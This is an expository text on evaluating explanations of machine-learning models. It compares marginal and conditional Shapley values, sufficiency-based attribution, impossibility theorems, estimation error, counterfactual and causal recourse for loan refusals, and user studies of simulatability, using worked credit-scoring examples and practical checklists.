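The marginal version averages the attributions that each r would give as a single reference. Averaging can change the attributions considerably. Suppose again that the lender has equally many past applicants in each of the eight rows of the loan table. Their average score is 0.725, so only 0.275 remains to divide, and the attribution for the applicant with all three faults becomes (0.10, 0.10, 0.075). Credit history now has three-quarters of the attribution of income, up from less than half, although the model is the same. Three-quarters of the past applicants had low income or high debt, so these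 faults no longer distinguish the applicant much from the comparison group.

In those eight rows no feature is related to any other, so the marginal and conditional versions agree. They come apart when features are correlated, and the simplest case is an exact copy. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take a model f = x1 that ignores x2. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always equal. For the input (1, 1):

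| Value function | v(nothing) | v(x1) | v(x2) | v(both) | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the conditional version, learning that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is also 1, so x2 raises the expected output and receives half the credit. The dummy property still holds, even though the model ignores x2, because the property concerns the game, and x2 adds something in the conditional game. As Sundararajan and Najmi explain, a conditional value function v depends on the data as well as the model f, so a guarantee about v no longer carries over to f.

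### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. An applicant's real income and debts may influence each other in ways nobody understands, but anyone running the program can set one input to any number and leave the others alone. The marginal average gives the effect of doing this, with the remaining features keeping their ordinary distribution. The argument relies only on the fact that a program's inputs cause its output, so it requires no causal knowledge about applicants.

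Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then approximated them with marginal averages, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should be defined with marginal averages instead, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve it by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a real dataset. They trained a linear model to predict how far diabetes would progress in a year, using ten features from 442 patients. The fitted model ignored seven of the features. Conditional Shapley values were nonzero for all seven, while values computed against a single reference input were zero. Conditional values could therefore badly mislead an auditor checking whether a model ignores a protected attribute, such as sex.

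Sparse data can also distort conditional values. Suppose the lender records income, debt and length of credit history so precisely that no two applicants share a value for any of them. Any one value then identifies the applicant and therefore the score. Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and each is first equally often, so the three receive equal shares whatever the model does with them. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data can produce this result. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close two values must be to count as a match.

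They prefer a single reference input, for which they prove a uniqueness theorem about the model itself. They also object to averaging of either kind because it can give different shares to features with identical roles. Take f = x1 + x2, where each feature is independently 1 or 2, and let p and q be the probabilities that x1 and x2 are 2. At the input (2, 2), x1 gets 1 − p and x2 gets 1 − q. Janzing and colleagues see no fault in this result. They argue that if the question is why this output differs from the average, the feature with the more unusual value should get more of the credit. That seems right, as long as the reader knows that the shares answer that question.

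The marginal version also has a weakness. In the copy example, it runs the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. The deceptive credit models that Rawal and colleagues tested exploited this weakness. The conditional version avoids such inputs in principle, but in practice someone has to estimate the conditional averages, for example by assuming that the features follow a bell-shaped distribution or by training a second model to generate realistic values. The attributions then depend on how good that estimate is.

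Chen and colleagues describe the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", the same choice that suppressor variables raise. The choice is easier to make for a particular use than in general. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if the supplier of x2 starts sending bad values needs the marginal answer, which is that nothing will happen. A medical researcher with two interchangeable blood tests may prefer the conditional answer, because either test would have carried the same information about the patient. For loan refusals and audits of them, the marginal or single-reference version fits better, since the complaint is about what the lender's model did. Sarpong and Commey also recommend the marginal version as the default for tabular data, with the conditional one as a supplement when features are inherently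 related, such as two columns that are functions of each other.

### A feature that guarantees the output and scores zero

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the game that defines Shapley values doesn't match the uses people propose for them, and that the values have mathematical properties we wouldn't expect of an explanation. They advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give an example of the mismatch in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

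Their model is a small regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1. If x1 = 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is. If x1 = 0, the output is −0.5 when x2 = 0 and 1.5 when x2 = 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), with output 1. All four possible inputs are equally likely, so the marginal and conditional Shapley values agree.

The average output is 0.75. Knowing only that x1 = 1 gives 1, knowing only that x2 = 1 gives 1.25, and knowing both gives 1. Therefore:

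φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½ (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

SHAP gives x1 a score of zero, even though x1 guarantees the output by itself, and gives all the credit to x2, even though x2 makes no difference as long as x1 stays at 1. Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading. They define a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the output, and they require that all irrelevant features, and only those, score zero. They also give examples with continuous features and a smoothly varying output, so the problem isn't confined to small trees.

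The zero is easier to understand if we compute the attribution against each possible reference input separately and then take the average:

| Reference input (x1, x2) | Its output | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

Changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output when starting from (0, 0) and lowers it by the same amount when starting from (0, 1), so the average is zero and shows neither effect.

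Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and replace the value function:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S at their present values guarantees the same output, and 0 otherwise

In the tree, v is 1 for {x1} and {x1, x2}, and 0 for {x2} and the empty set, so the corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Because this value function depends only on whether the output stays the same, it also works for models whose outputs are unordered categories.

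When the output is the decision, low income or high debt alone guarantees a refusal for the loan applicant with all three faults, but a short history does not. The corrected scores are therefore 0.5 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0 for history. Credit history never changes a decision, and the corrected scores reflect this, while the ordinary Shapley values for the score do not. But if the output is the exact score of 1.00, only a short history together with one of the other faults guarantees it, and the corrected scores become 1/6 for income, 1/6 for debt and 2/3 for history. Létoffé and colleagues let the evaluator set a tolerance within which two numerical outputs count as the same. With a tolerance of 0.20, the corrected scores return to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The corrected version therefore also requires a choice that can change the results.

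Defenders of SHAP can reply that it divides the difference between an output and the average output among the features, and was never presented as a way to identify which features guarantee the output. Janzing and colleagues set up the problem this way. In the tree, the difference is 0.25, and the calculation divides it correctly. On this view, "misleading" in Létoffé and colleagues' sense means only that SHAP values don't identify which features are sufficient for the output.

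The reply succeeds as a defence of the mathematics, but it is less helpful to the people who read the scores. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, cites earlier work on Shapley explanations for the view that a score of zero means no contribution, and a loan officer would probably read it that way too. The tree shows that this reading can be wrong. A zero can mean that the model never uses the feature or that the feature's effects cancel across the reference inputs, and the reader can't tell which from the score alone.

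Létoffé and colleagues also compared feature rankings from SHAP with those from nuSHAP, their tool for estimating the corrected scores, on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They scored the overlap between the top five features from 0 to 1 and concluded that the rankings had essentially no correlation, but the average overlap in their results ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers. Low overlap can't show which ranking is better, since the two tools measure different things. For complex models, nuSHAP checks its "guarantees" only on a sample of inputs, so a set of features that passes could still fail on an input outside the sample.

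### What an attribution cannot reveal

Many people use attributions to work out what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' measured survival. Their theorems concern inferences of this kind, for methods with two properties:

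- complete: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference inputs
- linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, except that the conditional version of Shapley values lacks the second. In the copy example, x1 gets 0.5 alone but 0.25 when its copy is present. The theorems therefore apply directly to the marginal and single-reference versions.

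Suppose a lender's risk score depends only on income. An applicant earns £30,000 and scores 0.70, and the reference applicant earns £60,000 and scores 0.20. Under one model, the score falls steadily between those incomes, so a small pay rise helps the applicant. Under another, it rises to 0.80 at £33,000 before falling to 0.20, so a small pay rise hurts. The attribution for income is 0.50 under both models, because completeness requires it to equal the difference between the two applicants' scores. Attributions can also differ when a small pay rise has the same effect. If a third model matches the first up to £33,000 but gives the reference applicant 0.60, its attribution for income is only 0.10.

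Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is general. For any behaviour of the model near the input, and any attribution you care to name, some model has both. A user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", faces this limit:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of switching to the second when that is true, each in the worst case over the possible models. Tossing a coin reaches the limit, with 0.5 for each.

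The result depends on several conditions. The feature needs a range of possible values around the input, and some of the reference inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include models that behave in the specified way nearby and change slope elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models have the same slope everywhere, so their attributions do reveal the behaviour. The theorem also doesn't cover the loan model, because its three features are yes-or-no, with no values between "low" and "adequate". Finally, the user must be relying on the attribution alone.

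Bilodeau and colleagues prove limits on what SHAP's users can infer, using two properties that SHAP has. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe the result as a proof that no attribution method can have a short list of reasonable properties all at once.

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often the inference fails for models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time, for suitable reference inputs. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 inputs per network, they moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range. They then tested whether the attributions could be used to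 predict which direction would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but were no better than guessing on images.

This result is less encouraging than the one from Spieker and colleagues' models of house prices and wine, where the attributions clearly correlated with the actual effects of changing features. The two experiments tested different changes in different models. Together they suggest that a SHAP value sometimes carries information about what a change would do, but that a user can't tell from the value itself when it does.

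The alternative is to ask the model. If the question is whether the output changes when a feature moves within some range, an evaluator can try random values in that range and look. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for this method:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here n is the number of queries, δ is the size of the range, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the feature. Specificity is 1 because a model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm. For one feature with L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries have about a 92% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

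Direct querying works better than SHAP here because it tests the inputs the question is about. SHAP runs the model mostly on other inputs and then reduces the results to one number per feature. In the loan model, a single query shows that raising the applicant's income alone leaves the score at 1.00, which can't be inferred from the attribution of 0.40.

### Estimation error

The Shapley values discussed so far are exact, but most SHAP values are estimates because an exact calculation takes too many runs of the model. With 20 features, it requires computing v for more than a million subsets. If the evaluator also averages over 1,000 reference inputs, one explanation takes about a billion runs.

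The simplest method draws random orders and averages the marginal contributions. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. For the loan applicant, low income adds 0.80 in half the orders and 0 in the other half, so the typical error after M orders is 0.40/√M. With 100 orders it is 0.04, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,600. One order is enough for history, which always adds 0.15. Shapley values are thus hardest to estimate for features that interact with others. Income and debt have equal Shapley values, but with 100 random orders one will usually get a larger estimate, and a reader might take this for a real difference.

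Kernel SHAP instead fits a weighted linear formula to the scores for a random sample of subsets. Its estimates vary from run to run and can also be slightly too high or too low on average.

Choosing reference inputs at random adds another error. Income's share was 0.10 when averaged over the eight equally common rows, but it was 0.40 for a quarter of the reference applicants and 0 for the others. An average over 100 randomly drawn applicants is typically off by about 0.017, or a sixth of the value, even if the calculation for each applicant is exact.

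A correct total is not evidence that the estimated Shapley values are accurate. The marginal contributions sum to that total for every ordering of the features, and Kernel SHAP imposes it as a constraint, so inaccurate estimates also sum to it.

For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values quickly. The user can choose either the marginal value function or a form of the conditional one based on how the training data passed through the trees. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give different attributions whenever features are correlated, so the choice matters even when there is no sampling error.

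### A checklist for Shapley values

1. Which question? A Shapley value is a share of the difference between this output and a reference output. If someone wants to know whether changing a feature would change the decision, query the model. If they want to know which features guarantee the decision, test sufficiency or use the corrected scores.
2. Which reference? Report the reference input or the group of inputs, along with its output or average output. Recompute the values with another reasonable reference. If the values are averages over many references, look at how widely the individual shares vary, since a zero may conceal large effects in opposite directions.
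3. Which value function? Software settings can be unclear about this, but there is a simple test. Add a column to the data that copies an important feature, and have the model ignore it. The marginal and single-reference versions will give the copy exactly zero. If it receives a systematic share of the credit, the software is using conditional averages.
4. How many samples? Report the number of orders or subsets and the number of reference inputs. Repeat the calculation with new random seeds and with twice as many samples, and don't report a ranking of two features whose order changes between runs.

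For the loan applicant, a complete statement would be: "This applicant's score is 0.95 higher than that of the reference applicant, who has no faults and scores 0.05. Low income accounts for 0.40 of the difference, high debt for 0.40 and a short history for 0.15. These contributions are exact, and features left out took the reference applicant's values. The contributions do not show what would happen if the applicant changed only one of the three features."

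## What counterfactual explanations assume and how to check them

A counterfactual explanation gives the loan applicant a changed version of the application that the model would approve, whereas Shapley values can't tell the applicant what to change. Anyone who can run the model can confirm the approval with one query. It is much harder to show that a real person could make the changes and would then get the loan.

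### Finding the closest approval

Many changed versions of an input usually receive the desired output, so Wachter and colleagues search for the closest one:

x* = arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, y′ is the desired score and d measures distance. The weight λ sets how heavily to penalize an x′ whose score differs from y′. Wachter and colleagues find the best x′ for one value of λ, then raise λ and repeat until the score is close enough to y′.

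For the loan applicant with all three faults, let d be the number of features changed, and let y′ be 0.5, the highest score that still gets a loan. The last two columns give the quantity to minimise:

| Change | New score | Distance | Total at λ = 10 | Total at λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| income alone, or debt alone | 1.00 | 1 | 3.5 | 11.0 |
| history alone | 0.85 | 1 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
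| history with either income or debt | 0.85 | 2 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| income and debt | 0.20 | 2 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| all three | 0.05 | 3 | 5.0 | 11.1 |

At λ = 40, changing both income and debt has the lowest total, and this change gets the applicant the loan. At λ = 10, a longer credit history has the lowest total but still leads to a refusal, so a search that stops too early would give the applicant useless advice.

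Real applications have features on different scales, such as pounds and years. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a starting point:

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between people's values for the feature and the feature's median. Dividing by it allows larger changes in features that vary widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. The formula needs adjusting for yes-or-no features because their median absolute deviation can be zero, as it is for debt if 60% of applicants have low debt, and dividing by zero is undefined.

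The choice of distance can determine which features change and whether their new values are possible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes to these inputs that would produce an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, the search moved one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6, neither of which is possible. With the distance above, the search changed exam scores and kept grade averages the same.

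In Wachter and colleagues' examples, the counterfactual search also changed race to white for both Black students, which is evidence that the network's prediction depends on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the features the output depends on.

### Measuring the result

Dembinsky and colleagues list an earlier review that found 66 measures for counterfactuals alone. Most of them assess one of six properties:

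- Validity is the share of counterfactuals for which the model really does give the desired output.
- Proximity is the distance from the original input, often computed as the sum of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ. Smaller is better.
- Sparsity is the number of features changed. Fewer is better.
- Realism, which most papers call plausibility, is how closely the changed input resembles real data. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, require values within the range of the dataset that don't make the input an outlier. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, want applicants who follow the advice to end up resembling past borrowers who repaid.
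- Actionability is the share of counterfactuals that change only what the person can change. Age, for example, can only go up.
- Diversity applies to a set of counterfactuals for the same person. One simple version is the average distance between pairs.

Improving one of these can make another worse. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, invent a lender that approves an application when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. Their applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, for a total of $200,000. People in this example save 30% of their salary, with individual differences that typically amount to $2,500. Three changed versions of the applicant reach the threshold exactly:

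| Version | Salary | Balance | Usual balance at that salary | Difference from usual, in units of $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | $75,000 | $25,000 | $22,500 | +1 |
| larger balance | $75,000 | $30,000 | $22,500 | +3 |
| higher salary | $100,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | −2 |
| both | $85,000 | $28,000 | $25,500 | +1 |

The larger balance is the closest counterfactual by Karimi and colleagues' measure of distance, and it changes only one feature. But only about one person in 740 on that salary would have so much in the bank. The counterfactual that changes both features is slightly further away, though it describes someone as ordinary as the original applicant. A search for the closest input tends to stop as soon as it crosses the threshold, whether or not anyone has that combination of features.

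Altmeyer and colleagues try to reduce this conflict by changing the model. During training, they generate counterfactuals and penalise the model when these don't resemble real examples of the desired class. They report that their measure of how unrealistic the counterfactuals were fell by up to 90%, and that valid counterfactuals required 19% less change to the input on average when some features had to stay fixed. A lender could train its own model this way, but an outside auditor has to work with the model as it is.

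### Hidden assumptions

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examine counterfactuals and the reasons that American law requires lenders to give when they refuse an applicant. They identify four assumptions behind the belief that such explanations are useful. The loan model satisfies some of them, but mainly because it is so simple.

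People often assume that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. Someone who needs a higher income can ask for a raise, work longer hours or find a new job. A new job would also reset their length of employment, so a lender that considers this might refuse them again despite the higher pay. If they wait for a raise instead, the same lender might accept a smaller one because their length of employment would have grown too. The loan model ignores length of employment, so any of these routes would work. But it can't distinguish an applicant who pays off a debt from one who moves it into a partner's name. Barocas and colleagues treat this kind of gaming as another result of the gap between features and actions.

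The distance formula also assumes that the spread of the training data puts features on a common scale. A year of employment might count as much as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. The scale makes no difference in the loan model, because every approval requires adequate income and low debt, but it matters for Karimi and colleagues' applicant. An extra $5,000 in the bank counts as a smaller change than an extra $25,000 in salary unless salaries vary more than five times as much as balances. Those spreads don't measure how hard this applicant would find it to save or earn more.

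Barocas and colleagues would prefer a scale based on the money, effort or time a change requires, although these differ from person to person. They also warn against always looking for the easiest change. Even if a decision depended largely on race, the explanation could mention only features within the applicant's control, and the applicant would never learn that there were grounds to contest the decision.

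Acting on a counterfactual explanation can conflict with other parts of a person's life. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance would be unwise to stay just because a refusal letter mentioned length of employment. The loan applicant might be able to clear the debt only by spending money set aside for medical treatment, which the lender has no data on. Other changes a person makes can also cancel the benefit of following the advice. An applicant who learns only that they need more income and less debt might switch careers without knowing that the lender values a long period in one job. In the loan model, the letter can safely leave out credit history because it never changes a decision.

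Finally, people assume that the model stays the same, that moving a feature in the recommended direction never makes the outcome worse, and that there are only two outcomes. The second assumption would fail if a model favoured people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, because an applicant who waited too long would lose the benefit. It holds in the loan model, where repairing a fault never raises the score, but an applicant who repairs only income or only debt still gains nothing. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) describes research on people who carry out only part of the advice and need new advice to continue.

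Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans. If this lender based its rate on the score, an applicant who improved their income and debt would pay the rate for a score of 0.20. A longer history would lower the score to 0.05 and reduce the rate, but a counterfactual for the refusal wouldn't include that change.

### When one change causes another

A counterfactual changes some features and holds the rest fixed, but an action that changes those features can change others too. Karimi and colleagues therefore object to treating counterfactuals as recourse, meaning what a person can do to get a different decision.

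The counterfactual that changes only the applicant's salary raises it by $25,000, to $100,000. But people in the example save 30% of their salary, so each extra dollar of pay also adds 30 cents to the bank balance, which is multiplied by five in the total. The total therefore rises by 1 + 5 × 0.30 = 2.50 for each extra dollar of pay. A raise of $10,000 is enough to add the missing $25,000 to the total, so the counterfactual overstates the necessary raise by a factor of 2.5.

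Side effects can also make the advice fail. Suppose that better-paid work is available only in an expensive city, and that every extra dollar of salary reduces the applicant's savings by 20 cents. Each extra dollar then changes the total by 1 − 5 × 0.20 = 0, so no raise will be enough.

Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes listed in a counterfactual is, in general, sure to work only if the changed features have no effect on any others. They propose searching instead for the cheapest action that changes the decision once its side effects are included. This requires equations that describe how the features affect one another. With those equations, the calculation for a raise to $85,000 has three steps:

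1. Work out what is particular to this person. The applicant has $2,500 more in the bank than 30% of their salary.
2. Apply the action by setting the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate the features that depend on it. The new balance is 0.30 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The equations also help to define actionability. Nobody can change their race. A person can't directly change their credit score either, but it may rise when they save more, so the search should allow it to change as a result of other actions.

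Karimi and colleagues compared the two approaches for 50 people in a German credit dataset whom a model had rated as risky. Following advice taken directly from counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. For one 32-year-old man, the counterfactual involved waiting until he was 38, while under the causal method he could wait one year and ask for $800 less. However, nobody tried to follow the advice. Karimi and colleagues calculated the effort with causal equations they had fitted themselves, so the percentages are only as reliable as those equations.

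Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They argue that accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public, and that counterfactuals are useful without them, for instance for finding errors. This defence is good for people who want to contest a decision, but weaker for people who want to know what to do next. When someone contests a decision because the lender recorded the wrong income, correcting the record changes only income, exactly as a counterfactual assumes.

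Galwaduge and Samarabandu note that researchers have used realism as a substitute for causal equations when these are unknown. This works in Karimi and colleagues' example, where the causal method produces the most realistic of the three versions. But features can occur together without one causing the other. For example, homeowners may have larger bank balances than tenants, so a counterfactual that changes both features would look realistic, even though buying a house doesn't increase a person's bank balance.

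### Many answers, and answers that expire

If Karimi and colleagues' applicant can change salary and balance separately, any raise r and balance increase b that satisfy r + 5b = $25,000 would get the loan. There are infinitely many such pairs, and someone has to choose which to present. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which their search can produce by starting from different random inputs. Barocas and colleagues see a limit to this, because a lender that provides enough of them will eventually reveal its model. In this example, anyone who knew that the rule was linear could work it out from two counterfactuals.

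When there are many counterfactuals to choose from, similar people can also receive different advice. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe two applicants with comparable finances, one of whom learns that a salary increase of 10,000 would be enough, and the other that they need a co-signer and a better credit score. They regard this as a sign of bias in the explanations, even if the model treats both applicants alike.

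Advice can also go out of date while someone is following it. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders routinely retrain credit models, and that borrowers can make this necessary by changing their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. Suppose the loan applicant spends a year raising their income and paying off their debt. During that year the lender retrains its model, and a short history now adds 0.50 to the score instead of 0.15. The applicant scores 0.55 and the lender refuses them again, although the counterfactual was true on the day the lender sent it.

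The closest counterfactuals are the most fragile because they only just meet the threshold for approval. If Karimi and colleagues' lender raised its threshold from $225,000 to $226,000, all three versions in the table would fail. Advice that goes further past the threshold is safer but requires the applicant to change more. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could keep the old model for people who have already received an explanation, or promise by contract to approve anyone who makes the recommended changes within a set period. A lender can also measure how quickly its advice becomes outdated by running last year's counterfactuals through this year's model and counting how many still lead to approval.

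### What people prefer

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people prefer the counterfactuals that score well on the usual measures. In a pilot, 20 crd-workers considered 20 refused loan applications and chose the more acceptable of two counterfactuals for each. Their choices matched those based on proximity in 63.81% of cases and those based on sparsity in about 69%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

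The 63.81% is not a general estimate of how often proximity predicts preferences. Choudhury and colleagues selected only pairs in which ordinary proximity favoured one counterfactual and a weighted version favoured the other:

weighted proximity = sum over features k of wₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

The weight wₖ represents how hard feature k is to change. In the pilot, the researchers used one set of weights for everybody, and participants often disagreed with it. One participant would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than borrow less. Proximity therefore did better than an alternative with poorly chosen weights, and it might have done better or worse on other pairs. The sample was also small, since 20 people and 20 applications give at most 400 choices. Even if the choices were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, and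 it is probably larger because one person's choices tend to be alike.

In the follow-up, 41 people completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they chose between pairs of counterfactuals for 25 refused applications, and Choudhury and colleagues used the choices to estimate a separate set of weights for each person. In the second, participants compared counterfactuals that were better by their own weights with others that were better by ordinary proximity, and they chose according to their own weights 80.2% of the time. This is the study's strongest result because it uses 15 comparisons per person and tests the weights on choices that the researchers hadn't used to estimate them.

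The interviewers also made changes larger and larger until participants rejected them. One participant would not consider any advice that required a credit score above 780, because reaching that score would take years of on-time payments. Participants showed no preference for round numbers, choosing them in 50.64% of cases.

Choudhury and colleagues used these findings to build a model of how people choose. It first discards any counterfactual with a change beyond the person's limit, then selects the remaining one with the lowest weighted proximity. It correctly predicted preferences in 27 of 32 cases (84.37%). The interviews produced 369 cases of this kind, but in the rest at least one option was unacceptable to the participant, so there was no real choice to predict. With only 32 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. Choudhury and colleagues also acknowledge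 that they tested the model on data from the study they used to develop it, which may have inflated the measured accuracy.

All the participants were imagining a refusal, and the researchers recruited many of those in the follow-up through student mailing lists and personal contacts. The studies are good evidence that people differ in what they find hard to change, but weaker evidence for any particular accuracy figure. They can't show whether people would manage to follow the advice they preferred.

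### Checking a counterfactual before sending it

1. Run the exact counterfactual through the model now in use, after rounding any figures for the letter. Then undo each change in turn, and drop any change that the approval doesn't need. If the lender started with all three repairs to the loan application, this step would remove credit history and keep income and debt.
2. Look for real people with similar values whom the lender approved and who repaid their loans. If there are none, look for a more realistic counterfactual, even if it is further away.
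3. Translate each change into an action and write down what else that action would alter. Run the model again with those side effects included. Also test what happens if the applicant falls a little short or goes a little too far.
4. Ask the applicant which changes are possible, and search again within those limits. If nothing remains, tell them. Under the loan model, someone with a low income who can't earn more has no way to get a loan, and they should know this before they struggle to pay off a debt for the sake of a new application.
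5. Run older counterfactuals through newer versions of the model to see how long they remain valid. Decide whether to guarantee the outcome, and until when.
6. Write down what the applicant must change together and what they must keep the same. The loan applicant's letter could read: "We would approve this application if you had an adequate income and low debt. Changing only one of these would not help. The length of your credit history did not affect our decision. We will honour this offer for 12 months, even if we change our model."

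## Testing whether people understand the model better

An applicant can find a refusal letter clear and still misunderstand how the lender's model works. An evaluator can test people's understanding by asking them to predict what the model will do. Simulatability is how well people can make these predictions after seeing explanations. The explanations have helped if people who saw them predict better than people who didn't.

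### Three kinds of test

In forward simulation, participants study examples of the model's outputs and then predict its output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. In bug-finding, they look at a model's outputs and judge whether the model is fit for use.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's original forward test shows the explanation along with the test input, and many explanations reveal the answer. Suppose a participant sees that the reference applicant scored 0.05 and that the test applicant's three faults contributed 0.40, 0.40 and 0.15. The total is 1.00, so the lender must have refused. The same addition works for every applicant, so the participant could get every answer right without learning anything about the "or" in the loan model. *InterroLang* (2023), which presents a system for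 explaining language models through dialogue, used this design, with four of its own authors and two students as participants. A better forward test shows explanations only for the examples that people study beforehand, not for the test inputs.

In counterfactual simulation the explanation can stay visible, because it describes the original input and not the changed one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the test as two predictions:

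without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)

with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

An evaluator can show a person an input, the model's output for it and an explanation, then ask them to predict the model's output for a changed input. The explanation can give away the answer if it already describes that change. For example, if the explanation is a letter promising approval to an applicant with adequate income and low debt, the person can answer a question about that exact change by repeating the letter.

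The loan applicant could repair one, two or all three faults, which makes seven possible changes. A participant who subtracts the attributions of the repaired faults from 1.00 predicts five of the seven decisions correctly. The two wrong predictions are for repairing credit history along with either income or debt, where subtraction gives 0.45 and the model gives 0.85. But a participant who ignores the explanation and always answers "refuse" also gets five right. The evaluator needs to choose test cases on which always giving the same answer scores poorly, and to measure how well people predict without explanations.

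In bug-finding tasks, participants use the explanation to judge the model, so the explanation has to be visible. However, participants can sometimes judge the model from its outputs alone. If a classifier labels a poodle as a beagle, they can reject the model without looking at the heatmap.

These tests are harder to design when the model writes free text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that explains its news summary by saying that a summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article on the Paris Olympics opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording. The evaluator therefore has to ask about a property of the text, such as whether it mentions a particular event.

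### Predicting a model's outputs

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of simulation test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The study tested five kinds of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule that makes the output very likely; a series of edits that leads to a different output; a prototype, or similar typical example; and a composite of all four.

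In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for changed inputs, first without explanations of the originals and then with them. Hase and Bansal balanced the forward test so that the model was wrong on half the inputs, which meant that people couldn't succeed by giving the true label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations:

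| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
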